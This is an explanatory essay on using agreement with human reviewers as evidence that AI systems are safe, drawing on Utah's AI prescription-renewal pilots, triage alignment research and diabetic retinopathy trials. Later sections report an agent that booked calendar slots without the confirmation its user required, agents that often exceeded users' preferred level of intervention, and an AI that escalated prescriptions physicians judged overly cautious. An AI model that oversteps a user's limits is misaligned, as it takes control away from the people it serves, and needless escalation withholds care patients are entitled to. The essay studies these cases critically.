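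Doctronic's contract lists agreement between physicians and the AI as a benchmark but leaves the state to decide how much is enough. It requires the company to report agreement on approvals and denials separately, which is more informative than one combined figure.

Doctronic's first phase covers 250 patients across the whole list of drugs, not 250 for each class, which is an average of little more than one patient per drug. Requests will cluster on the most common medicines, so physicians could finish the phase without seeing any renewals for many of the others.

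Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, which differs from the contract. If the parties have changed the plan, phase two will be a much weaker test. The same article, written seven months into the partnership, reports that Doctronic was still in phase one. The state's page on Legion, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, lists the phases but does not show which one Legion has reached.

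These pilots measure an approval rate, as defined earlier, because the physicians review a decision that the AI has already made. Automation bias could therefore raise the figure. In phase two, physicians may also be more inclined to agree because objecting means questioning a drug that the patient may already have collected.

### What 250 requests can establish

To exceed 98% on 250 requests, Legion's system must agree on at least 246, so the threshold allows up to four disagreements. By the same 5% standard as the earlier calculations, a system with four disagreements in 250 could still have a long-run disagreement rate of 3.6%. The second threshold allows up to nine disagreements in 1,000, which is compatible with a long-run rate of 1.6%.

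Another way to judge the thresholds is to ask how often systems of different quality would pass them.

| System's true disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |

A system that disagrees with physicians 2% of the time is slightly worse than the first threshold is meant to allow, but it would still pass nearly half the time. If the company could retry with another 250 requests after failing, the chance of passing at least once would be 69%. The second threshold is far better at stopping such a system, but by the time it applies, the system has already been sending prescriptions to pharmacies before any physician has reviewed them.

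Every disagreement counts equally toward both thresholds, however serious it is. A system that renews every dangerous request can therefore still score well, like the system in the earlier example that approved every payment. If one request in 200 were dangerous and the physician objected only to those, the disagreement rate would be 0.5% and the system would very probably pass both thresholds. The state could still stop the system, but someone would have to read the six or so disputed cases.

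Harms may also be too rare to appear at all. If none of the 250 requests led to a harmful renewal, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 12 harmful renewals per 1,000. If all four permitted disagreements were harmful renewals that the physician caught, the limit rises to 36 per 1,000. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of being absent from the first 250 requests and a 29% chance of being absent from all 1,250.

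These limits also assume that the physician recognises every harmful renewal, since shared errors count as agreements.

### The 99.2% match cited at launch

Before the pilot began, Doctronic gave Utah regulators a comparison of its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported at the launch that the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the data convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed the state's Department of Commerce. Doctronic's website presents the result under the heading "99% Accuracy".

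The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), all of whom own shares in Doctronic. The AI first interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received that note, held a video visit with the patient and wrote a separate note. An OpenAI language model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, then read both notes and judged the two treatment plans compatible in 496 of 500 cases.

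The standard for a match was generous. In one pair that the paper prints in full, a woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The AI's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and it proposed a strep test, with an antibiotic only if the test was positive. The clinician recorded that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the woman for strep without waiting for a test. The language model marked these plans as a match. The AI's plans also tended to cover several possible diagnoses, which makes a clinician's shorter plan more likely to be compatible with one of them.

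Stricter comparisons of the same notes gave lower figures. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the language model gave the pairs an average similarity score of 6.1 out of 10. A study of a different AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, counted a match only if the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals were all the same (ACSH, *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*). That system matched physicians in 56.8% of 461 urgent-care visits (UCSF CODEX, *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*). The two systems may differ in quality, but the definition of a match probably explains much of the gap.

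Despite the AI's low match rate with physicians at Cedars-Sinai, Hayat and colleagues report that expert reviewers rated 77.1% of its recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'.

Hayat and colleagues write that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy", because they didn't follow up the patients. They also acknowledge that reading the AI's note first may have anchored the clinicians, and they recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the note.

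Even a perfect study of urgent care would not have settled whether an AI could safely handle renewals. The most common conditions among the 500 patients were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, which are new complaints that usually pass. A renewal requires judging whether a drug that someone has taken for months or years is still suitable, which may depend on a change in kidney function or blood pressure that the patient hasn't noticed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledges this difference in a memo. It describes the management of chronic disease as the setting in which a patient's past records are most informative, and says that neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures the information in those records.

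### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published results from the Doctronic pilot in May 2026. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

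If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, these percentages imply the following results for every 100 requests.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| **AI escalated** | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| **Total** | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The overall agreement rate is therefore about 85%. The 6.5 requests in the top row matter most for a decision on autonomy, because in phase two these prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. They are a quarter of the requests physicians wanted to look at more closely.

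Most of the disagreements were probably not dangerous. In an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's AI office wrote that Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in each disagreement, and that the ratings ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But the risk ratings cover only the disagreements, so a renewal that both the AI and the physician wrongly approved would not have been rated.

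A 91% agreement rate would fall far short of Legion's first threshold. It amounts to 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 requests, while Legion is allowed at most four. The comparison is rough because Legion handles fewer drugs and only stable patients, whose cases should be easier to agree on.

The state described the AI's caution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would give more patients quick renewals, but the 91% figure comes from the more cautious version. A retuned system would approve some requests that the old one escalated, and physicians would need to review a new batch to find out how often they agree with those approvals.

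The physician reviewers work for Doctronic, the company whose product they were judging. But they objected to nearly one recommendation in ten, so they weren't approving everything by reflex.

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. According to the state's memo, a pharmacy record may lack information such as recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital letter saying that a doctor has stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, the AI may recommend the renewal and the physician may approve it because neither knows about the change. More careful reviewers would not solve this problem unless they asked for records the AI didn't have.

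The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to a patient's full medical record a condition of renewal, but recommended encouraging patients to share their records instead, partly because many people have no regular doctor. It also argued that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposes requiring recent laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic that are on the list.

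The memo's stronger argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the AI's. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. This is a good reason not to hold the AI to a standard that existing services don't meet. But it also weakens agreement as evidence, because if clinicians usually approve refills after a quick look, an AI can match their decisions without a careful review either.

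### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. According to the state's data, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases that the AI had recommended for renewal, compared with 91% for the first physician alone. The second physicians therefore sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

Statisticians call it *discrepant analysis* when evaluators revise an agreement rate by re-examining only the disagreements, the practice that the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests rejects. If A is the original agreement rate and r is the share of disagreements that the second reviewer settles in the system's favour, then

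revised rate = A + (1 − A) × r

The revised rate can't be lower than the original agreement rate, A, because r, the share of disputed cases decided in the AI's favor, can't be negative. In this case, the revised rate is 0.91 + 0.09 × 2/3 = 0.97. Settling the disputed cases by coin toss, the FDA's example, would still have raised the rate to about 95.5%.

The bias comes from leaving the agreements alone. If the second physicians had reviewed those as well, and had objected to a share s of them, the formula would be

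revised rate = A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × r

The revised rate would have fallen back to 91% if the second physicians had questioned 6.6% of the renewals that the first physicians approved. That much disagreement is plausible, since they reversed two-thirds of the first physicians' objections.

Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to the disagreement one would expect between reviewers. That is plausible, but it implies that second physicians would also question some of the renewals that the first approved. Suppose the second physicians are as strict as the first and would approve 91% of all the recommended renewals. Out of every 100, at least one physician approves 97, so both approve 91 + 91 − 97 = 85. Each approves six that the other questions, and both question the remaining three. Someone could then report the same reviews as 97% (at least one physician approved), 91%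 (a typical physician approved) or 85% (both approved).

In this example the two physicians agree with each other on 88 of the 100 cases, close to the 91% agreement between a physician and the AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. A fair comparison requires second physicians to review a random sample of all the cases. If they see only the disputed ones, physicians will appear to disagree with each other more than they do, and the AI will look better by comparison.

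A second opinion is still useful for the patient, who may get a prescription without an unnecessary laboratory test. It could also show that the first physician was too cautious. But the result is not a better estimate of agreement.

The 99.2% study used a version of the same procedure. A physician re-examined the 97 pairs of notes in which the language model had found different leading diagnoses, and could easily tell which note the AI had written. The physician thought the AI's note was better in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, and couldn't choose in 17. In the other 36, the two diagnoses were the same but worded differently. Counting those as matches would raise agreement on the leading diagnosis from 81% to about 88%. Nobody checked whether the language model had also matched diagnoses that were different. The researchers at Cedars-Sinai guarded against this by having physicians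 review a random sample of the matching cases along with all the mismatches.

### The physicians' objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a physician reassesses the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

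The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that medical specialists had vetted the pilot before launch. Officials invited the board to examine the pilot's data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

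The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, when a physician can still stop a bad renewal. It is less convincing about the later phases, which the board also had in mind. The board worried that nobody would notice when a drug had stopped being suitable. Concordance rates would not reveal this if the AI and the reviewing physicians lacked the same information. Measures of patients' outcomes could, but most are due only in the later phases, according to the state's status report. The state will therefore have to rely heavily on agreement when it decides whether to relax the review.

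In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board that reported concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. The College asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had raised related concerns in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. As Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them, there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for the system's errors. Mello was also concerned about losing the visits that expiring prescriptions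 prompt, because physicians use them to check on other health problems. TechTarget also reports her warning about "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a system after approval with much less scrutiny.

The state has since acted on several of these points. It published the five-month data, started an independent review and formed a working group with the medical board. Its May memo proposed that Doctronic remove a clause saying it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The memo also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of that kind. The state's slides list one drug as removed.

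Flecainide shows how little the agreement data could contribute to such a decision. Clinicians knew the drug was risky before they saw any results from the pilot. The first phase spread 250 patients over 191 drugs, so it might have included one or two people taking flecainide. If a physician had agreed to renew their prescriptions, the drug would have looked safe.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

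Utah expanded the program in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots for prescription refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, notes that the pilots could eventually let AI systems provide medication and care plans without human review. Two large health systems, the University of Utah and Intermountain, also signed contracts to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

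The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, leaves more to the AI than the renewal pilots do. In a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, so the AI only has to judge whether to continue it. Nolla's AI chooses the initial drug itself. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this pilot will also pass through three stages of physician review. Agreement figures from Doctronic or Legion don't measure how well an AI system chooses an initial drug.

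Outside evaluators joined the program at the same time. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, provides for state-vetted auditors and lets the company share de-identified patient data with them for "statistical validation." It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. These provisions address two of Mello's criticisms of the Doctronic pilot.

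If the auditors only recalculate the company's agreement rate, they can catch false reporting and arithmetic errors, but they will miss any mistakes that the AI and the physicians share. They would learn more by re-examining a random sample of the approved prescriptions using each patient's full medical record.

The state is also working on permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that Utah's AI office posted in November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The first phase of the Doctronic and Legion pilots could meet this definition, but the second could not, because physicians review every case only after the prescription has gone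 out.

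## Decisions where the operator's choice defines the right answer

Agreement with the operator is much stronger evidence in matters of taste, priority and permission than in matters of fact. If a company lets a clerk choose the letterhead, decide which of two honest suppliers to pay first, or say whether the AI system may send payments at all, the clerk's choice settles what the system should do. The clerk can't be wrong about which letterhead they prefer in the way a physician can be wrong about whether a drug still suits a patient.

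When the operator's choice defines the right answer, the operator's accuracy *h* in the earlier formulas is 100% by definition. There are no shared errors, the system's accuracy equals its agreement rate, and the company wants the system to imitate the operator. The system is even correct to adopt a preference the clerk has just stated, though adopting the clerk's view on a factual question in this way would be sycophancy.

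Agreement is also desirable for some decisions that have better and worse answers. If the clerk is accountable for a payment, to the company or in court, the clerk has a strong claim to decide it. A system that follows the clerk is also easier to predict. Colleagues who know that the clerk pays small suppliers first can plan around a system that does the same. If the system departs from that habit in 3% of cases, even for good reasons, someone has to find out which cases those are. These are reasons to want agreement, but they aren't evidence that the system is correct, because a predictable system can still make mistakes.

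When an agent needs permission, a good result doesn't make up for acting without it. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, describe a user who tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any language review session to a calendar. The agent asks first one day, but two days later it books a sensible, free slot without asking. Thirty people read such week-long logs and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had been respecting the user's limits overstepped them, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting them. The participants were judging someone else's calendar, so the drop may differ for people whose own agent ignores their limits.

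### Triage without an agreed answer

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that focuses on decisions on which experts disagree. DARPA (2022) said at launch that the programme would measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in such cases. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, argued that conventional evaluation fails there because it needs people to agree on the right outcomes. The first subject was battlefield triage, in which medics short of staff and supplies choose whom to treat first. DARPA (2023) assigned separate teams to measure how people decide, build the algorithms and run the evaluation.

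Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and proposes scoring the algorithm's alignment with that person as a way to establish appropriate trust.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the score. The researchers choose an attribute, such as how strongly a medic prioritizes saving the most lives over treating the worst injured. The medic works through a series of scenarios, and each decision receives a value on that attribute. The researchers turn these values into a probability distribution, do the same for the AI system, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

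This compares overall tendencies, which is a looser test than an agreement rate. A medic and a system could each favour the larger number of patients in six of ten scenarios, and so have identical distributions, yet make the same decision in only two of the ten.

The first results were mixed. In a trial run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict how much participants trusted a decision-maker whose choices they had seen. Participants didn't know whether the decision-maker was a person or an AI system. Cohn and colleagues then revised the scenarios and found the expected link between alignment and trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for another, concern for patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, the link appeared for both. The rescored result is weak support, because changing the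 scoring after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely.

The programme's evaluation team later obtained clearer results with 64 military medical staff. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The programme's target for its second phase was also 85%, up from 60%, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors.

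These results show that people would rather delegate to a system that decides as they do, but not that its decisions are good for the casualties. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI system's decision matched the participant's own. Since the participants had no triage expertise, their higher trust isn't evidence that the system triaged well.

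Disagreement among experts also doesn't give each of them the right to decide. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how much a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. If an army forbids this favouritism, a system that copies it agrees with the medic but makes the wrong decision. The medic's priorities are the standard only where someone with the authority to delegate the choice has left it to the medic.

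A forced choice between two systems also doesn't show how many people would rather use neither. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, let 121 participants decline every system they were offered. They used each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values to build three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants declined all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

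Participants most often chose to seek advice from the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant favoured, so some may have actually preferred the "opposite" one. Even so, the refusals suggest that an operator can agree with a system's values and still not want it to act alone.

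### Measuring a system against the person's own consistency

If the operator's choice is the standard, the standard changes whenever the operator chooses differently. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, allowed for this by testing people twice. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered them again two weeks later. In the revised version of the paper, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one participant at a time and predicted that person's answers to questions whose answers it had not seen.

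Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing a simulation's accuracy by this figure gives a *normalised accuracy*:

normalised accuracy = (simulation's matches with the person) / (person's matches with themselves)

A score of 1 means that the simulation predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own later answers do.

| Source of the predicted answers | Matches with the person's first answers | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the common answer to the person's own consistency |
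|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The normalisation allows for people's inconsistency, but 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. The last column is more useful to a manager. It shows that the interview took the simulation halfway from that baseline, which uses no information about the individual, to predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeat them.

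A score of 1 isn't the maximum either. If people repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, a system can match them up to 89% of the time under the earlier limit for inconsistent operators, which gives a normalised accuracy of 1.12. Correlations need a different adjustment. On questions with ordered answers, the fullest simulation's correlation with participants was 0.64, and the participants' correlation with their own later answers was 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by the square root of 0.76 gives 0.73, and adjusting for the simulation's slight inconsistency raises this to 0.74.

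The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the sample's average choice (0.28). When participants played again, their own choices differed from their first by 0.21. A system that predicts a clerk's opinions well may therefore be useless for predicting how the clerk spends money.

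The revised paper also replicated an earlier criticism by Peng and colleagues, that simulated individuals mostly behave like a generic person. A simulation built from demographic details agreed with one given no information about the participant 75% of the time, and with the actual participant only 61% of the time. When the interview and survey were added, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the participant 73%. The accuracy figures still come from one sample of Americans, but the manager could use the same test by running the invoice system a second time without any information about the clerk. If the system's choices match the generic version's more often than the clerk's, most of its agreement with the clerk comes from choices that anyone might make.

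### When obeying an order does worse than inferring a preference

Even when nothing counts except what the operator wants, an order can fail to express it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed this with a mathematical model of a person who gives orders to a robot, their word for any autonomous system. The value of an action depends on its features, such as cost and speed, and on how much weight the person gives to each. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action, choosing each one with probability proportional to

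exp(value / β)

When β is close to zero the person almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large the orders are nearly random. The robot doesn't know the weights and has to infer them from past orders. Its *obedience* is the probability that it does what the person ordered, which is an agreement rate. Its *autonomy advantage* is

Δ = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

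A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person, so its rate of obedience falls to the share of orders that meet that standard. Similarly, a perfect system agrees with a clerk only as often as the clerk is right.

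Suppose the clerk may choose which of two suppliers to pay first. Supplier A offers a $200 discount for prompt payment and supplier B offers $120, but B has been waiting 15 days longer, and the clerk values each extra day at $10. By the clerk's own priorities, paying B first is worth $270 and paying A first is worth $200, but late on a Friday the clerk picks A. A system that has learned how the clerk values discounts and waiting time pays B first, which is worth $70 more to the clerk.

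The result reverses if the system's model leaves something out. Perhaps the clerk picked A because A had threatened to stop deliveries, and avoiding that is worth $100. Paying A is then worth $300 in total, so overriding the order costs the clerk $30. The system can't detect this loss because its model doesn't include the threat.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but still gained from acting on inferred preferences. It is therefore much safer for a developer to include too many considerations than too few.

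Milli and colleagues also devised a way to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether any set of weights would make that order the best choice. If no feature is missing, it should nearly always find one. If it often can't, the person is probably responding to something outside the model, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, robots that used this check did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

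These results come from theory and simulation, and real people's mistakes are less orderly than the formula assumes. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Their model also treats an order only as evidence of what the person values. That works for choosing between suppliers, but not for deciding what the system is permitted to do. If the clerk says that the system may not pay anyone without asking, it lacks permission to do so even if it has correctly inferred that the clerk would approve the payment.

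### Scoring the two parts separately

Many decisions involve both a question of fact and a question that the operator should decide. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing AI decision-makers, includes a triage case in which an injured thief has the more serious wounds. The severity of each patient's injuries is a question of fact, but whether the thief's conduct should count against treatment is a question of values. Cohn and colleagues separated the two in their revised scenarios by showing everyone an injury-severity estimate calculated from the patient's vital signs, so participants with different priorities could work from the same medical facts.

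The same distinction applies to office work. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out 200 old files. The user decides which files they want deleted, but may be wrong about whether colleagues also have access to them. An evaluator can separately record whether the user wanted a file deleted, whether colleagues had access to it, and whether the agent had permission to act.

| Question | What settles it | What to report |
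|---|---|---|
| Does the user want the file deleted? | The user's choice, made without seeing the agent's | Agreement rate, next to how often the user repeats the same choice later |
| Do other people have access to it? | The sharing settings | Accuracy, with the share of shared files that the agent missed |
| May the agent delete it without asking? | The user's or company's instructions | Share of actions that stayed within them |

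Suppose an agent matches the user's choice to delete or keep on 180 of 200 files, and the user repeats 90% of their own choices two weeks later. The agent then predicts the user's wishes about as well as the user does. But colleagues have access to 20 of the files, according to the sharing settings, and the agent has identified only 12 of those. If the user also thought the other eight were private, and both chose to delete them, all eight count as agreements. The agent has learned which files the user wants to keep, but it shouldn't delete any until it can read the sharing settings reliably.

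The evaluator should also tell the user about the eight shared files and ask again, because the user's first answer was based on a mistake. If the user now wants to keep six of those files, the agent's agreement with the user's informed choices falls to 174 out of 200, or 87%.

Averaging an agent's score for work quality with its score for keeping to the user's preferred level of intervention would hide failures on the second. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and agent software with simulated users and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two scores. Claude Opus 5 had the highest quality score, 65.1 out of 100, but acted at the preferred level only 52.4% of the time. When AI judges rated how trustworthy the agents were, their ratings mostly reflected the quality of the work and depended little on whether the agents overstepped. A company that uses an AI judge to score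 its agents should therefore check directly against the instructions whether each agent had permission to act as it did.

Even the user's informed choice may not be enough to justify deleting a file. If colleagues have equal rights to it, the evaluator needs their answers too.

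## Checks that do not depend on the operator's choices

When a decision has a right answer, as most decisions about invoices do, the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from the clerk. Some of it can come from an auditor with bank records, a forged invoice added to the pile as a test, or a supplier's complaint three months later. These checks catch different mistakes, and some cost far more than others.

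### An independent reference standard

A reference standard is independent when the people who set it rely on neither the operator nor the AI system. Ideally, they also have better information than either. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR against such a standard in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. After the trial, it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician.

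Staff at ten primary care clinics took the photographs for the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then scanned the thickness of the same patients' retinas and took wide-field stereo images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the clinic photographs. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the wide-field images without seeing the system's answers, and the majority determined the final grade.

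Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a test correctly clears, was 90.7% after an adjustment for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

Agreement with an ordinary eye doctor would have been a poor test. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected, on average, 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. If a doctor catches 33 of 100 cases and the system catches 87, they can agree on at most 46, made up of 33 that both catch and 13 that both miss.

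An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts graded the same photographs the system saw. The researchers attribute the lower figure in the trial partly to the reference standard's wider images, and partly to less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment. If experts see only the system's photographs, neither they nor the system can detect disease outside the frame, and the test counts their shared error as a correct answer.

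*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind at a German diabetes hospital. The system graded 26 patients' disease as milder than an ophthalmologist did when examining their eyes through dilated pupils. In 23 of those cases, an ophthalmologist who read only the photographs also gave too mild a grade. The system under-graded 4.8% of patients compared with the eye examination, but only 0.9% compared with the ophthalmologist who read the same photographs.

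Other results from the hospital were less favourable than the trial's. Only 63.4% of 875 patients received a grade, because the rest had no usable photographs. The grade matched the eye examination exactly in 54.2% of graded patients and was too severe in 41.0%. This test was harder than the trial because it used four grades instead of two, patients' pupils were not dilated for the photographs, and there was no second attempt after the system rejected an image.

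Other evaluations have mostly found that IDx-DR misses little serious disease, but they differ on how often it raises false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies and estimated 95% sensitivity and 91% specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) found 99.3% sensitivity but only 69.0% specificity in Poland.

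The choice of standard can also change the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review, cites a Dutch evaluation in which the system's sensitivity was 91% under one classification of the disease and 68% under another. A company therefore needs to decide what counts as an error before it sees any results.

Missing cases can also make a system look more accurate than it is. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled sensitivity of 94% across 34 real-world studies of retinopathy software, but that figure covers only images clear enough to grade. In the IDx-DR trial, 40 patients lacked a complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

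An independent standard can reveal both when a system is copying the operator and when the two make the same mistakes, provided the standard includes information that neither had. Such a standard is expensive to produce. The trial needed a second set of photographers, cameras and expert readers. The system's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

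### Auditing cases where the clerk and the system agree

An auditor can establish the right answer for a sample of invoices, though an accounts department can't afford to do this for every one. The sample has to include invoices on which the clerk and the system agree, because both may have made the same error. A review of disagreements alone, such as the one behind Utah's revised figure of 97%, can't find these shared errors.

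The rule of three gives the sample size. If 1% of all matches were shared errors, 300 randomly chosen matches would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if an audit of about 300 matches finds no errors, the shared-error rate among matches is probably below 1%. If the auditor finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. At 20 minutes per invoice, the audit takes 100 hours.

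The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor would notice only half of them, the limit after 300 clean results is 2%. A random sample also contains few hard cases. In the earlier example, 5% of invoices were hard and the system matched the clerk on 60% of those, so only about nine of the 300 audited matches would be hard. Nine clean results are compatible with a shared-error rate as high as 28% on hard invoices. The auditor can bring that limit down to 5% by auditing a separate sample of 59 hard matches and finding no errors.

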